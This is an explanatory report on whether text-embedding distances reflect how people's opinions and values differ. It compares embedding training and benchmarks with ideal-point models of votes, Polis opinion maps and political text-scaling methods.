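# Do text embeddings recover the dimensions along which people's values differ?

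## What embeddings measure and what it means for people to differ

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a computer model assigns to a piece of text, so that texts the model treats as similar get similar lists. Search engines use embeddings to find documents that answer a query, and researchers use them to sort large collections of text by subject. More recently, researchers have begun to use them to measure disagreement. If two people each write down an opinion, the distance between the two lists seems to measure how far apart their opinions are. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) cites a recent audit of online deliberations that used the similarity between embeddings as a participant's utility, meaning how much a proposed question was worth to that person. Whether embeddings can be used this way depends on what training makes the distance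 between them reflect, and on what it means for people to differ.

### From a sentence to a list of numbers

An embedding comes from an encoder, a neural network that turns a text of any ordinary length into a fixed number of numerical values. Most encoders begin as language models. BERT, which Google released in 2018, produces a separate list of numbers for every word in a sentence, and the simplest way to get one list for the whole sentence is to average them. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) found in *Sentence-BERT* that this works badly. Across seven collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, the similarity between the averaged BERT lists had a mean rank correlation of 0.55 with the ratings, compared with 0.61 for GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same numbers in every context.

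They trained BERT further by running two copies with identical weights, one on each sentence of a pair, and adjusting the weights according to how the resulting lists of numbers compared. This raised the correlation to 0.75. The method is also much faster. Plain BERT has to process two sentences together to compare them, so finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 50 million runs, or 65 hours. With one list per sentence, it takes about five seconds. But the encoder computes each sentence's list without access to the other sentence, and the same list has to be used for every later comparison, whether of topic, tone or opinion.

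To compare two texts, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. For embeddings $u$ and $v$ with $n$ numbers each,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i^2}}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length cancels out, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine of 1. Opposite opinions don't score near −1. Yanitski and Westbury (2026) explain in *semanticfa* that nearly all sentences share many features of language use, which keep their embeddings pointing in broadly the same direction. Even unrelated sentences score well above zero, and negative scores are rare.

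### What training and testing reward

*Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes contrastive training as the dominant method for training modern encoders. It moves the embeddings of paired texts closer together and those of other texts further apart, so the choice of pairs determines what it means for two embeddings to be close. According to *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (2025), the pairs are usually a forum question and its answer, the title and body of a web page, or the title and abstract of a scientific paper. One popular encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, was trained on more than a billion pairs.

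Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, give the details for a family of models from Alibaba, the largest of which assigns 4,096 numbers to a text. In simplified form, the quantity that training makes as small as possible is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}+\sum_k e^{s(q,d_k^-)/\tau}}$$

Here $q$ is a query, $d^+$ its match, each $d_k^-$ a non-match, $s$ the cosine similarity and $\tau$ a constant that controls how heavily the closest non-matches count. The loss falls when the query moves toward its match relative to everything else. (The full version also counts other queries and documents from the same training batch as non-matches.)

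The formula has no term for opinion. Suppose someone on a forum asks whether the city should raise its minimum wage. An answer in favor and an answer against are both good matches for the question, so training pulls both toward it and therefore toward each other. Most of the non-matches are about other subjects, so recognizing the subject can lower the loss considerably. Matched pairs do carry some information about stance, since the headline and body of an opinion column usually argue for the same side. But the loss penalizes confusing the two sides only if an opposing column is among the non-matches, and even then the column may be excluded. Zhang and colleagues drop a non-match from the calculation if it scores more than 0.1 above the true match, on the assumption that it is probably a good match with the wrong label. This rule could exclude a near-copy of the query that takes the opposite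 stance.

The one exception is an encoder trained on examples of contradiction. Reimers and Gurevych trained theirs on about a million sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. This training pushes the encoder to separate "yes" from "no". *BaIT* (2022), a system for judging news articles, therefore uses both kinds of encoder. A similarity-trained encoder finds the sentences in an article that bear on the headline, including ones that contradict it, and a contradiction-trained encoder then helps sort agreement from disagreement.

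Contradicting a statement is different from taking the other side of a debate. Many of the sentence pairs in this kind of data come from photo captions, where the conflict is over what a picture shows. Opposing sides of a debate also need not contradict each other. For example, "taxes pay for schools" and "taxes punish work" could both be true. Spotting contradictions is also not a standard ability of encoders. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) tested more than 25 embedding models on whether a statement lies closer to a consistent statement than to a contradictory one. Guessing would give 50%. The best model scored 74%, and 57% when the contradictory statement had nearly the same words. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 39% overall. The statements came from formal descriptions of how concepts relate, so this is a test of logic rather than of opinion.

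Benchmarks push encoders in the same direction as the training data. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) assembles more than 500 tasks for comparing encoders, with a standard English selection of 41. The English tasks include finding documents that answer a query, spotting duplicate questions, grouping papers and forum posts by subject, and rating how similar two sentences are. A few involve classifying film reviews or tweets as positive or negative, which is the closest the selection comes to opinion. None tests whether two texts take the same side on an issue. *BEIR* (2021) describes one of the tasks, ArguAna, as finding the best counterargument to a given argument, so an encoder scores well on it by placing an argument next to its rebuttal.

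The rating scale for textual similarity also gives credit for a shared topic. In *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017) asked people to score sentence pairs from 0, for completely dissimilar, to 5, for the same meaning. Two sentences that share a topic but are not equivalent get a 1. Raters gave a 3.0 to a pair of captions about a girl in water, one with goggles and a swimming cap and the other without. Four of the five leading systems scored the pair between 4.0 and 4.8, and the fifth gave it 0.1. *Determining Semantic Textual Similarity using Natural Deduction Proofs* (2017) notes that in SICK, another common test set, contradictory pairs score a little above average for relatedness.

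These choices are reasonable for search, since someone looking for material on the minimum wage probably wants both sides. But they make distance track semantic similarity, which is closeness in subject and meaning regardless of the side a text takes. Blair and colleagues contrast this with preferential similarity, under which two texts are close if people who endorse one tend to endorse the other. One of their examples pairs an opinion that something should be legal with a near-copy that says "illegal". The encoder scored the near-copy's similarity to the original at 0.87, compared with 0.82 for a paraphrase of the original.

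The two kinds of similarity often coincide, because people who agree tend to use the same words. *Towards Quantifying the Distance between Opinions* (2020) describes a debate on trade unions in which "collective bargaining" appeared in 60% of the claims on one side and in none on the other, so a measure based only on that phrase could partly separate the two sides. In many of the paper's other debates, though, the texts for and against were very similar.

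### Disagreement as a table of people and statements

We can define disagreement without reference to wording by recording who accepts which statements in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Two statements have a correlation of 1 if exactly the same people accept both, −1 if each person accepts exactly one of them, and 0 if a person's answer to one doesn't help predict their answer to the other. Statements lie on one dimension when the same people accept or reject them together. A statement and its opposite lie at opposite ends of the same dimension. Political scientists call a person's estimated position on such a dimension an ideal point. Psychologists analyze questionnaires in much the same way and call the dimensions factors.

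Take four people and four statements:

| | Raise the minimum wage | Do not raise the minimum wage | Protect abortion access | Restrict abortion access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| Ben | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| Cal | reject | accept | reject | accept |
| Dee | reject | accept | reject | accept |

One dimension accounts for the whole table. Anyone who knows which end of it a person occupies can fill in all four answers.

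Cer and colleagues used a simple baseline to compare the wording of two sentences. They represented each sentence as a list with one place for every word, writing 1 if the word appears in the sentence and 0 if it does not, and took the cosine between the two lists. The two wage statements have four and six words and share four, so their cosine is 4/√24, or about 0.82.

| Pair of statements | Similarity of wording | Correlation across people |
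|---|---|---|
| Raise / do not raise the minimum wage | 0.82 | −1 |
| Protect / restrict abortion access | 0.67 | −1 |
| Raise the minimum wage / protect abortion access | 0 | 1 |
| Do not raise the minimum wage / restrict abortion access | 0 | 1 |

The order is reversed. Grouping the statements by wording yields a wage cluster and an abortion cluster, but these four people do not differ along that division, since each of them accepts one statement from each cluster. A trained encoder would produce different numbers and would not put the unrelated pairs at zero, but its training favors keeping the two wage statements close.

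The same thing happens if the measure compares people. If we pool the words of the statements each person accepts, Ann and Cal, who disagree about everything, have a cosine similarity of 0.76. Ann and Ben agree about everything, but their similarity would be zero if Ann had written only about wages and Ben only about abortion.

A better encoder could fix some of this by learning that "do not" reverses a statement. The link between wages and abortion is harder to learn, because it depends on the people in the table and not on what the statements say. If we add one person who wants a higher minimum wage and restricted abortion, and another who wants the reverse of both, the correlation between the first and third statements drops from 1 to 0.33. The table then needs two dimensions instead of one, while the correlation between the two wage statements stays at −1. The statements themselves haven't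 changed, so no fixed distance between them could match both groups of people. An encoder might still pick up the link from text in which writers take both positions together, but its distances would then reflect those writers' views, and other populations might combine the positions differently.

The table also helps distinguish three things that researchers sometimes conflate. Stance is whether a text is for or against a stated claim or policy, called its target, and it corresponds to a single cell. Two people who have never heard of each other can agree or disagree in stance if they address the same topic, and *Recognising Agreement and Disagreement between Stances with Reason Comparing Networks* (2019) aims to detect this kind of agreement and disagreement. Ideology is a pattern that links a person's positions on many issues, so it is visible only across several columns. In the example,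 we can tell Ann's stance on abortion from her support for a higher minimum wage because ideology links the two.

Values are general goals or principles, such as security or equality, that people rank differently. The table has no column for values. Ann might want a higher minimum wage because she values equality and Ben because he thinks poverty makes a neighborhood less safe, and their rows would still be identical. Text may have an advantage over votes here, since people often write down their reasons, but that advantage is not easy to exploit. Reimers and Gurevych tested their encoder on arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, where two arguments counted as similar only if they made similar claims for similar reasons. The encoder's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.74 when it was trained on arguments about all three topics, and at 0.51 when it was trained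 on two and tested on the third.

The claim that embeddings recover the dimensions along which people differ depends on three comparisons with what people do. The first is whether people who endorse an opinion also endorse the opinions that lie near it. The second is whether the distances between survey questions match how people's answers to them correlate. Yanitski and Westbury report an example from personality testing of how this match can fail. One encoder gave "I am the life of the party" a cosine of 0.35 with "I keep in the background", which describes the opposite kind of person, and only 0.32 with "I make friends easily", which describes the same kind. The third comparison is whether people whose writing is embedded close together also vote and answer the same way.

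## How votes and answers reveal the dimensions of disagreement

To check embeddings against how people vote, researchers need a position for each person, which they can't observe directly. Political scientists infer it from a table of how each person responded to each statement. Their standard tool is the spatial model of voting, which treats each voter as a point on a line and assumes voters prefer policies closer to that point. The same mathematics works for survey answers, with "agree" and "disagree" in place of "yes" and "no".

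### From distances to answers

Put a voter at position $x$, the ideal point. If yes wins, the result is a policy at position $y$. If no wins, it is a policy at $n$, often the status quo. The usual assumption is that a voter's dissatisfaction with a policy grows with the square of its distance. The advantage of yes over no is then the squared distance to $n$ minus the squared distance to $y$:

$$(x-n)^2-(x-y)^2=2(y-n)x-(y^2-n^2)=2(y-n)\left(x-\frac{y+n}{2}\right)$$

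Both squares contain $x^2$, which cancels, so the advantage is a linear function of the voter's position. It is zero at the cut point, the midpoint between the two policies. If the yes policy lies to the right of the no policy, everyone to the right of the cut point prefers yes.

Real votes are less tidy, so the model adds random noise to the value of each option. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity*, use noise from the Gumbel distribution, because the difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows a logistic curve exactly. The probability of a yes is then

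$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(x-b)}},\qquad a=\frac{2(y-n)}{\sigma},\qquad b=\frac{y+n}{2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise. Normally distributed noise gives a slightly different curve, but Gerrish and Blei (2012), in *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, say that the choice has little effect on real legislative data.

Suppose the yes policy is at 0.5, the no policy is at −0.5 and $\sigma$ is 1, so that $a=2$ and $b=0$. A voter at 1 has a squared distance of 0.25 to the yes policy and 2.25 to the no policy. The advantage of yes is the difference, 2, so the probability of a yes vote is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.88. For a voter at −1, the probability is 0.12.

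| Item | Voter at −1 | Voter at 0 | Voter at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=2$, $b=0$ | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| $a=-2$, $b=0$ | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| $a=0$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Swapping the two policies turns $a$ into $-a$, so a statement and its negation are the same item with the sign reversed. When $a$ is 0, the voter's position drops out of the formula and the item divides nobody. In practice, almost everyone supports most such items, so many researchers write $ax+c$ instead of $a(x-b)$ to allow for this. Gerrish and Blei call $a$ the bill's polarity and $c$ its popularity. With $a=0$ and $c=3$, every voter says yes with probability 0.95, and we can't infer anyone's position from their vote.

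Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, point out that this is also the standard model of educational testing, known as item-response theory. In testing, $x$ is a student's ability, $b$ is a question's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. The model also works in two or more dimensions. The ideal point then has several coordinates, $a$ becomes a direction, and a line or flat surface replaces the cut point.

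We know neither the voters' positions nor the policies', so the method has to estimate both from the votes. For the 105th US Senate, with 100 members and 534 votes that were not unanimous, a one-dimensional model has 1,168 unknowns, one for each senator and two for each vote. If we knew either the senators' values or the votes' values, we could estimate the other set by a form of regression. Clinton and colleagues therefore draw plausible values for each set in turn, given the latest values of the other, and repeat this many thousands of times.

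### What the votes cannot determine

The votes depend only on the product $a(x-b)$, and many different sets of positions give the same product. Reversing the sign of every $a$, $b$ and $x$ leaves it unchanged, so we can't tell from the votes which end of the line is the left. Doubling every $x$ and $b$ while halving every $a$ also leaves it unchanged. For example, a voter at 2 facing an item with $a=1$ and $b=0$ has the same 0.88 probability of voting yes as the voter at 1 in the table. Adding the same constant to every $x$ and $b$ has no effect either. In two dimensions, neither does rotating the voters and items together.

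In statistical terms, these features are not identified, so researchers have to fix them by convention. In one dimension, Clinton and colleagues suggest placing two legislators at chosen points, such as the liberal Edward Kennedy at −1 and the conservative Jesse Helms at +1. Another option is to give the positions a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the scale can still be flipped. A map with $d$ dimensions needs $d(d+1)$ restrictions. For a two-dimensional map, researchers can supply the six restrictions by fixing both coordinates of three legislators.

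Researchers label the ends of an axis "liberal" and "conservative" after looking at who is there. The distance between two people on the map also has no natural unit. A different scale or direction from a vote measure should therefore not count against a text measure, which is one reason researchers compare the two by correlation. Comparisons over time need further assumptions. If every senator appears to have moved to the right, we cannot tell from the votes alone whether the senators moved right or the proposals moved left.

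### Two measures of Congress

The best-known reference measure is DW-NOMINATE, from a family of methods that the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal began developing in the 1980s. It gives members of Congress positions on two dimensions and links sessions through members who served in more than one, so that scores from different years share a scale. In the model above, satisfaction falls with the square of distance, so a voter far from both policies very strongly prefers the closer one. NOMINATE instead uses a bell curve, which flattens out far from the ideal point, so the same voter is nearly indifferent.

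Clinton and colleagues use a model with squared distances and normal noise. It is Bayesian, so it starts with a loose assumption about where the positions might be and produces a range of plausible values for each. They compared it with W-NOMINATE, the single-session version of NOMINATE, on the House of 1999–2001, and the two sets of positions correlated at 0.996. This suggests that the calculations are sound, but it isn't independent evidence that the positions are right, because both methods use the same votes and nearly the same theory.

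The ranges also show how uncertain individual ranks can be. In the Senate of the same years, Susan Collins had a 98% chance of being the 50th senator from the left, but 22 senators had a noticeable chance of being the 33rd. A vote-based measure can separate the parties very well and still leave the order of members within a party uncertain.

### How many dimensions

Researchers choose the number of dimensions by adding them one at a time and checking how much each one improves the fit. More dimensions nearly always improve the fit to the votes used to estimate them, so careful researchers test the model on votes left out of the estimate, or check whether the unexplained variation looks like random noise. Raw accuracy can also mislead, because if 90% of members vote yes, guessing yes for everyone is right 90% of the time. A better statistic is the proportion by which the model reduces the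 errors from that guess.

*Partition Decomposition for Roll Call Data* (Leibon, Pauls and colleagues, 2011) describes two conflicting estimates of how many dimensions are needed to explain votes in the US Congress. Poole and Rosenthal found that one or two were enough for all but two periods of American history, and that a one-dimensional model correctly predicted more than 80% of all votes. James Heckman and James Snyder used factor analysis and concluded that a full account usually requires at least five.

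Leibon and colleagues think both camps are partly right. They grouped senators with similar voting records, subtracted each group's typical pattern from the votes, and looked for new groups in what remained, repeating this until the remainder was indistinguishable from random data. In the Senate of 2003–2005, the first round gave essentially a single party dimension, and the second split the senators in a way that did not follow party. In the Senates of 1941–1943 and 1963–1965, even the first groups did not fit along one line. The two camps are therefore applying different standards to some extent, because one dimension can predict most votes in a modern Congress and still leave a real pattern in the rest.

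A model that fits well on average can still describe some people badly. Gerrish and Blei found that a one-dimensional model matched 98% of House votes in 2009–2010, but only 80.0% of the votes of Ron Paul, a Republican who opposed military involvement abroad, and 83.3% of those of Baron Hill, a Democrat who supported gun rights. The model places both men near the middle, although neither is a moderate on those issues.

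They then let each member's position shift with the bill's subject, which they inferred from its text. On a resolution praising the volunteer program AmeriCorps, the ordinary model got 31 of 408 votes wrong, and the adjusted model got one wrong. A model with so many more adjustable numbers should fit somewhat better, but this one also fitted held-out votes better across 12 years of data. Because the shifts are tied to named issues, they are also easier to interpret than an ordinary second or third dimension, whose meaning researchers have to work out from the votes.

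There is less reason to expect a single dimension among the general public than among legislators, whose parties bundle issues together. Leibon and colleagues cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that individuals' political beliefs are full of inconsistencies. When people combine positions in different ways, as in the earlier example of wages and abortion, describing their differences takes more than one dimension.

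Upadhyay, De and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Opinions and Online Discussions*, studied a day of reader comments from Yahoo's news, finance and sports sites and its Newsroom app. For each discussion, they looked for the smallest number of dimensions that could reproduce every upvote and downvote. One dimension was enough for about 25% of discussions, about 60% needed two, and the rest needed more.

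This is weaker evidence against a single left–right line than it seems. The one-dimensional model has no cut point, so it allows only two camps, and each comment gets upvotes from one camp and downvotes from the other. If people ranged from left to right and different comments divided them at different places, the discussion would count as two-dimensional. The discussions that needed three or more dimensions are stronger evidence, but the model has to fit every vote, so a single careless vote can add a dimension. The algorithm also finds only an upper limit on the number of dimensions needed.

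### The Polis opinion map

Polis, an online platform for public consultations, applies a simpler method to ordinary participants. People submit short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on those of others. As Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, explains, the software turns the votes into a map in three steps:

- It fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. If agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as 0, and 70% of voters agreed, everyone who did not vote gets 0.7.
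- It reduces the table to two dimensions by principal component analysis, which finds the flat surface that lies as close as possible to all the participants, measured by squared distance.
- It divides the participants into groups by k-means clustering, which places a chosen number of centers so that people are as close as possible to their nearest center.

Grossi objects to each step. Filling in missing votes attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. Principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data, and clustering can put someone in a group whose center is far from their own views. The problem with principal component analysis may be modest. Clinton and colleagues tried it on the 1999–2001 House and got a broadly similar ordering, although it distinguished less well between members at the extremes. That result may not carry over to Polis, because participants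 leave many more votes missing than legislators do.

Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations. The median conversation had 128 statements and about 32 votes per participant, so most of a typical vote table is empty before the software fills it in. The software also chooses which statements people see. Its usual formula gives a statement with ten agreements and no disagreements 121 times the weight of one with ten disagreements and no agreements, if both are equally far from the center of the map. The software automatically records people as agreeing with the statements they write. When Gelauff predicted people's views on their own statements from their other votes, 18.5% of the predictions were that they would disagree.

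The software maps opinion in two dimensions to fit a screen, so the map isn't evidence that opinion has two dimensions. The software also limits the result to between two and five groups, and it reported two in 74.6% of the conversations. Each update starts from the previous one, so the result depends on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, and the result matched the reported number in 70 of 112 conversations. A report that the public "split into two camps" may therefore partly reflect the software, so the original votes are a safer reference than the groups.

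### What votes leave out

The spatial model assumes that people vote for the option they prefer, and that once we know their positions, one person's vote gives no further information about another's. Party discipline violates both assumptions. If party leaders on both sides persuade members to vote with their party, the effect appears in the model as a difference in views. Clinton and colleagues note that the estimated positions will then be more polarized than the true ones.

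A legislator's estimated position can also shift because they take on a new role, even if their views stay the same. In May 2001, Senator James Jeffords left the Republican Party, which gave the Democrats control of the Senate and made Tom Daschle majority leader. Jeffords's estimated position moved to the left, but Daschle's rank changed more, from about the 10th most liberal senator to the 41st. Clinton and colleagues suggest that majority leaders may moderate their positions, but they warn against drawing broad conclusions from one case.

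Control of the agenda limits what votes can reveal. Members of Congress can vote only on proposals that reach the floor, so their votes don't show disagreements that leaders keep off the agenda. Polis has a similar problem. In the conversations that Gelauff studied, organizers wrote a median of 23 statements before voting began, and they could reject statements from participants.

Strategic votes can place a legislator's estimated position at the wrong end of their party. The best-known example is the Squad, a group of six progressive House Democrats that includes Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. They sometimes voted against Democratic bills they thought did not go far enough, which put them on the same side as Republicans who thought the bills went too far. The standard model gives each bill only one cut point, so it treats a no vote from the left as evidence of being closer to the Republicans.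 Voteview, the website that publishes NOMINATE scores, reports that a few votes on border funding moved Rashida Tlaib, Ilhan Omar and Ayanna Pressley from among the most progressive Democrats toward Ocasio-Cortez's more moderate estimated position.

Fowler and Lewis (2026), in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, adjusted the standard model to allow for protest votes. In their version, when at least 90% of the majority party votes yes, each member of that party has some individual probability of voting no in protest, whatever their position. For the House of 2021–2023, the standard model ranked members of the Squad between 56th and 187th most liberal, while the adjusted model ranked them as six of the seven most liberal. Protest votes are only about 1% to 3% of the total, according to *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds* (UChicago News),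 so a small number of votes can greatly change a member's estimated position.

The Squad's placement on the far left is a weak test of the new model, because their odd scores were one of the reasons for building it. Campaign donations provide stronger evidence because the model does not use them. The adjusted scores correlate more strongly than the unadjusted ones with positions estimated from donations, even in years before the Squad was elected.

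Fowler and Lewis also found that adding ordinary dimensions did not reproduce their adjusted scores. The choice of model also affects how extreme other legislators appear. *Text-Based Ideal Points* (Vafa, Naidu and Blei, 2020) reports that Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, looks somewhat moderate in a one-dimensional model of Senate votes. Two-dimensional DW-NOMINATE ranks him as the third most extreme Democrat, but it also uses his votes from other sessions, so the second dimension may not explain the whole difference.

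Since votes are an imperfect guide, it makes sense to look at other behavior too. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (Meisels, Huang and Tang, 2026) compared NOMINATE with positions estimated from campaign donations and from the policy pages of candidates' websites. The three measures agreed fairly well across all House candidates, but agreement within parties was much weaker and more variable. Among Democrats, the donation scores had a correlation of 0.017 with NOMINATE and a slightly negative correlation with the website positions.

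Both results are possible because the parties are so far apart. Suppose two measures put every Democrat near −1 and every Republican near +1, and that the differences within each party are pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the parties are the same size, the measures will correlate at about 0.92 overall and at zero within each party.

The choice of measure can change a study's conclusions. Meisels and colleagues asked whether more conservative Democrats vote against their party more often. For the same legislators, the estimated effect was 0.73 with NOMINATE, 0.21 with the website positions and 0.04 (indistinguishable from zero) with the donation scores. NOMINATE probably overstates the effect, because the same votes determine both a member's position and their rate of voting against the party.

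Meisels and colleagues combine the measures into a consensus position for each candidate. They calculate the distance between every pair of candidates on each measure, then find the single set of positions that best preserves all of those distances. The results cover 5,389 candidacies from 2016 to 2024. Democrats' donation scores still correlate with their consensus positions at only about 0.2. Meisels and colleagues say there is rarely a "ground truth" to check against, and they leave open whether what the measures share reflects sincere beliefs, strategy or party loyalty.

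Reference measures such as NOMINATE are therefore estimates too, so a weak correlation between NOMINATE and a text measure within a party could come from errors in either one. If half of a reference measure's variance within a party were random noise, even a text measure that recovered every member's true position would correlate with it at only $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71.

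## What text scaling requires of a valid measure

Errors in the votes can make a good text measure look bad, but people on opposite sides also write differently for many reasons besides their politics, which can make a bad measure look good. Political scientists ran into this second problem well before modern embeddings, in text scaling, the task of estimating where parties or politicians stand on a dimension from what they write or say. Early methods produced plausible scales that sometimes measured the wrong thing, so researchers came to require a series of tests. The same tests apply to distances between embeddings.

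### Three ways to turn word counts into positions

Wordscores, which Michael Laver, Kenneth Benoit and John Garry introduced in 2003, starts from reference texts with known positions. Each word gets the average position of the reference texts, weighted by how common the word is in each. Suppose the reference texts are a left-wing manifesto at −1 and a right-wing one at +1, and "unions" makes up 0.3% of the words in the first and 0.1% in the second. The left-wing text gets three quarters of the weight, so the score for "unions" is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1, or −0.5. The position of a new text is the average score of its words. Words like "the" score near zero and pull every new text toward the middle, so researchers usually stretch the results afterward.

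The analyst chooses the dimension by choosing the reference texts, but every other difference between those texts also affects the scores. If the left-wing manifesto is 20 years older than the right-wing one, old-fashioned words will count as left-wing.

Slapin and Proksch (2008), in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time‐Series Party Positions from Texts*, did away with the reference texts. They tried their method, Wordfish, on German parties from 1990 to 2005. It treats the number of times word $j$ appears in text $i$ as a draw from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with the average

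$$\lambda_{ij}=\exp(\alpha_i+\psi_j+\beta_j\theta_i)$$

Here $\alpha_i$ allows for the length of the text and $\psi_j$ for how common the word is. The text's position is $\theta_i$, and $\beta_j$ is how strongly the word's use changes with position. Suppose a word with $\beta_j=0.5$ appears 10 times on average in a text at position 0. In a text of the same length, it would appear 16.5 times on average at position 1 and 6.1 times at −1.

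The exponent has the same form as $ax+c$ in the voting model, with words in place of bills. Wordfish has to estimate the positions and the words' values together. As with votes, the counts can't determine which end of the scale is the left.

Both methods pool all the words in a text, whatever its subject, so a senator who talks mostly about farming gets a position based mostly on farming words. Vafa and colleagues designed the text-based ideal point model to separate the subject from the slant. In slightly changed notation, the average count of word $v$ in document $d$ by author $s$ is

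$$\sum_k t_{dk}\,w_{kv}\,e^{x_s h_{kv}}$$

where $t_{dk}$ is how much of the document is about topic $k$, $w_{kv}$ is how common the word is in that topic, $x_s$ is the author's position and $h_{kv}$ is the word's slant. In speeches about gun control, for example, senators on both sides say "gun", but those on the left say "background checks" more often and those on the right say "constitutional rights". The model finds the topics itself and uses neither votes nor party labels.

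Vafa and colleagues compared the results with positions estimated from Senate votes. They also tested Wordshoal, which runs Wordfish on each debate separately and then combines the results. It needs texts sorted by debate, so they couldn't use it on tweets. The correlations with the vote-based positions were:

| Texts | Wordfish | Wordshoal | Text-based ideal points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches, 2009–2011 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
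| Speeches, 2011–2013 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Speeches, 2013–2015 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| Tweets, 2015–2017 | 0.87 | – | 0.94 |

Accounting for topics seems to help with speeches, although Wordshoal, which also separates topics, did worse than Wordfish in one of the three Senates. On tweets, plain Wordfish performed almost as well as the newer model.

### The largest difference in the texts

Nothing in the Wordfish formula refers to politics. The method looks for the positions that best account for the word counts, so the scale follows the largest systematic difference in word use. Imagine that a left-wing and a right-wing party each published manifestos in 1995 and 2025, all of the same length, with these counts:

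| Word | Left, 1995 | Right, 1995 | Left, 2025 | Right, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| workers | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| enterprise | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Soviet | 30 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| internet | 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 |

The two parties' manifestos differ by a factor of two in how often they use "workers" and "enterprise", while the manifestos from 1995 and 2025 differ by a factor of 30 in how often they use "Soviet" and "internet". Based on these words, Wordfish would put the two 1995 manifestos at one end of its scale and the two 2025 manifestos at the other. Mixing speeches with press releases could similarly produce a scale that measures genre.

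In a real case from 2010, Proksch and Slapin ran Wordfish on speeches in the European Parliament and found that the scale followed parties' support for European integration more closely than their left–right positions. *Political Text Scaling Meets Computational Semantics* (Nanni, Glavaš and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to five languages and two parliamentary terms, with 25 parties in each. It compared Wordfish's estimates with party positions from the Chapel Hill survey of experts. The estimates had average correlations of 0.17 and 0.19 with support for integration in the two terms, and of 0.03 and 0.08 with left–right position.

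Nanni and colleagues also tested their own method, SemScale, which averages the embeddings of the words in each text. It puts the two texts with the lowest cosine similarity at opposite ends of the scale and places the others between them according to their similarities. This assumes that the two least similar texts are also the furthest apart politically. With SemScale, the correlations with support for integration rose to 0.43 and 0.30, but the scale measured left–right position poorly, with correlations of only 0.19 and 0.06.

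The scale may also have picked up who was in power. Nanni and colleagues found that the verbs most typical of one end included "rebuild", "alleviate" and "investigate", while those at the other included "demand" and "criticize", which they read as a division between governing and opposition parties. Researchers have had similar trouble in parliaments on the British model, where government and opposition speeches differ whichever party is in office. If a party's position jumps every time it wins or loses an election, the measure is probably picking up its role in government or opposition.

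### Agreement with an independent reference

In a 2013 review, Justin Grimmer and Brandon Stewart urged researchers to validate text methods each time they use them, because a method that works on one set of texts can fail on another. The usual first check is to correlate the estimated positions with a reference measure based on votes, surveys or expert judgment. A low correlation is an obvious failure, but a measure can also fail by matching a different dimension better than the one the analyst wanted, as in the European Parliament. Validation therefore needs more than one reference measure.

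The reference also has to be independent of the text measure, which is harder to ensure with language models. Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT-3.5 which of two US senators was more conservative, for all 5,151 pairs of senators who served in 2019–2021, in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*. They turned the answers into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing one senator over another depends on the difference between their positions. They gave ChatGPT only each senator's name, party and state, not speeches or votes. These positions correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.967.

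ChatGPT's training data could have included NOMINATE scores or articles that relied on them, but Wu and colleagues argue that the model did not simply repeat them. The most liberal senators are Elizabeth Warren and Kamala Harris on NOMINATE, but Bernie Sanders and Warren on the ChatGPT scale. Political activists in a survey also named Sanders and Warren. ChatGPT is therefore unlikely to have copied the scores wholesale, but NOMINATE could still have influenced some of its answers.

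### Agreement within parties

In the earlier example of two noisy measures, the gap between the parties was enough to produce a correlation of 0.92. A measure based on nothing but party labels can do even better. Suppose again that there are two parties of equal size with averages of 1 and −1, but that the spread of 0.3 within each party now reflects real differences between members. A measure that gives every member their party's average has a correlation with the truth of

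$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.3^2}}\approx 0.96$$

Yet the measure contains no information about who is more conservative than whom within either party. (Strictly, a correlation with a constant is undefined, but it would be zero if we added a little random noise to break the ties.)

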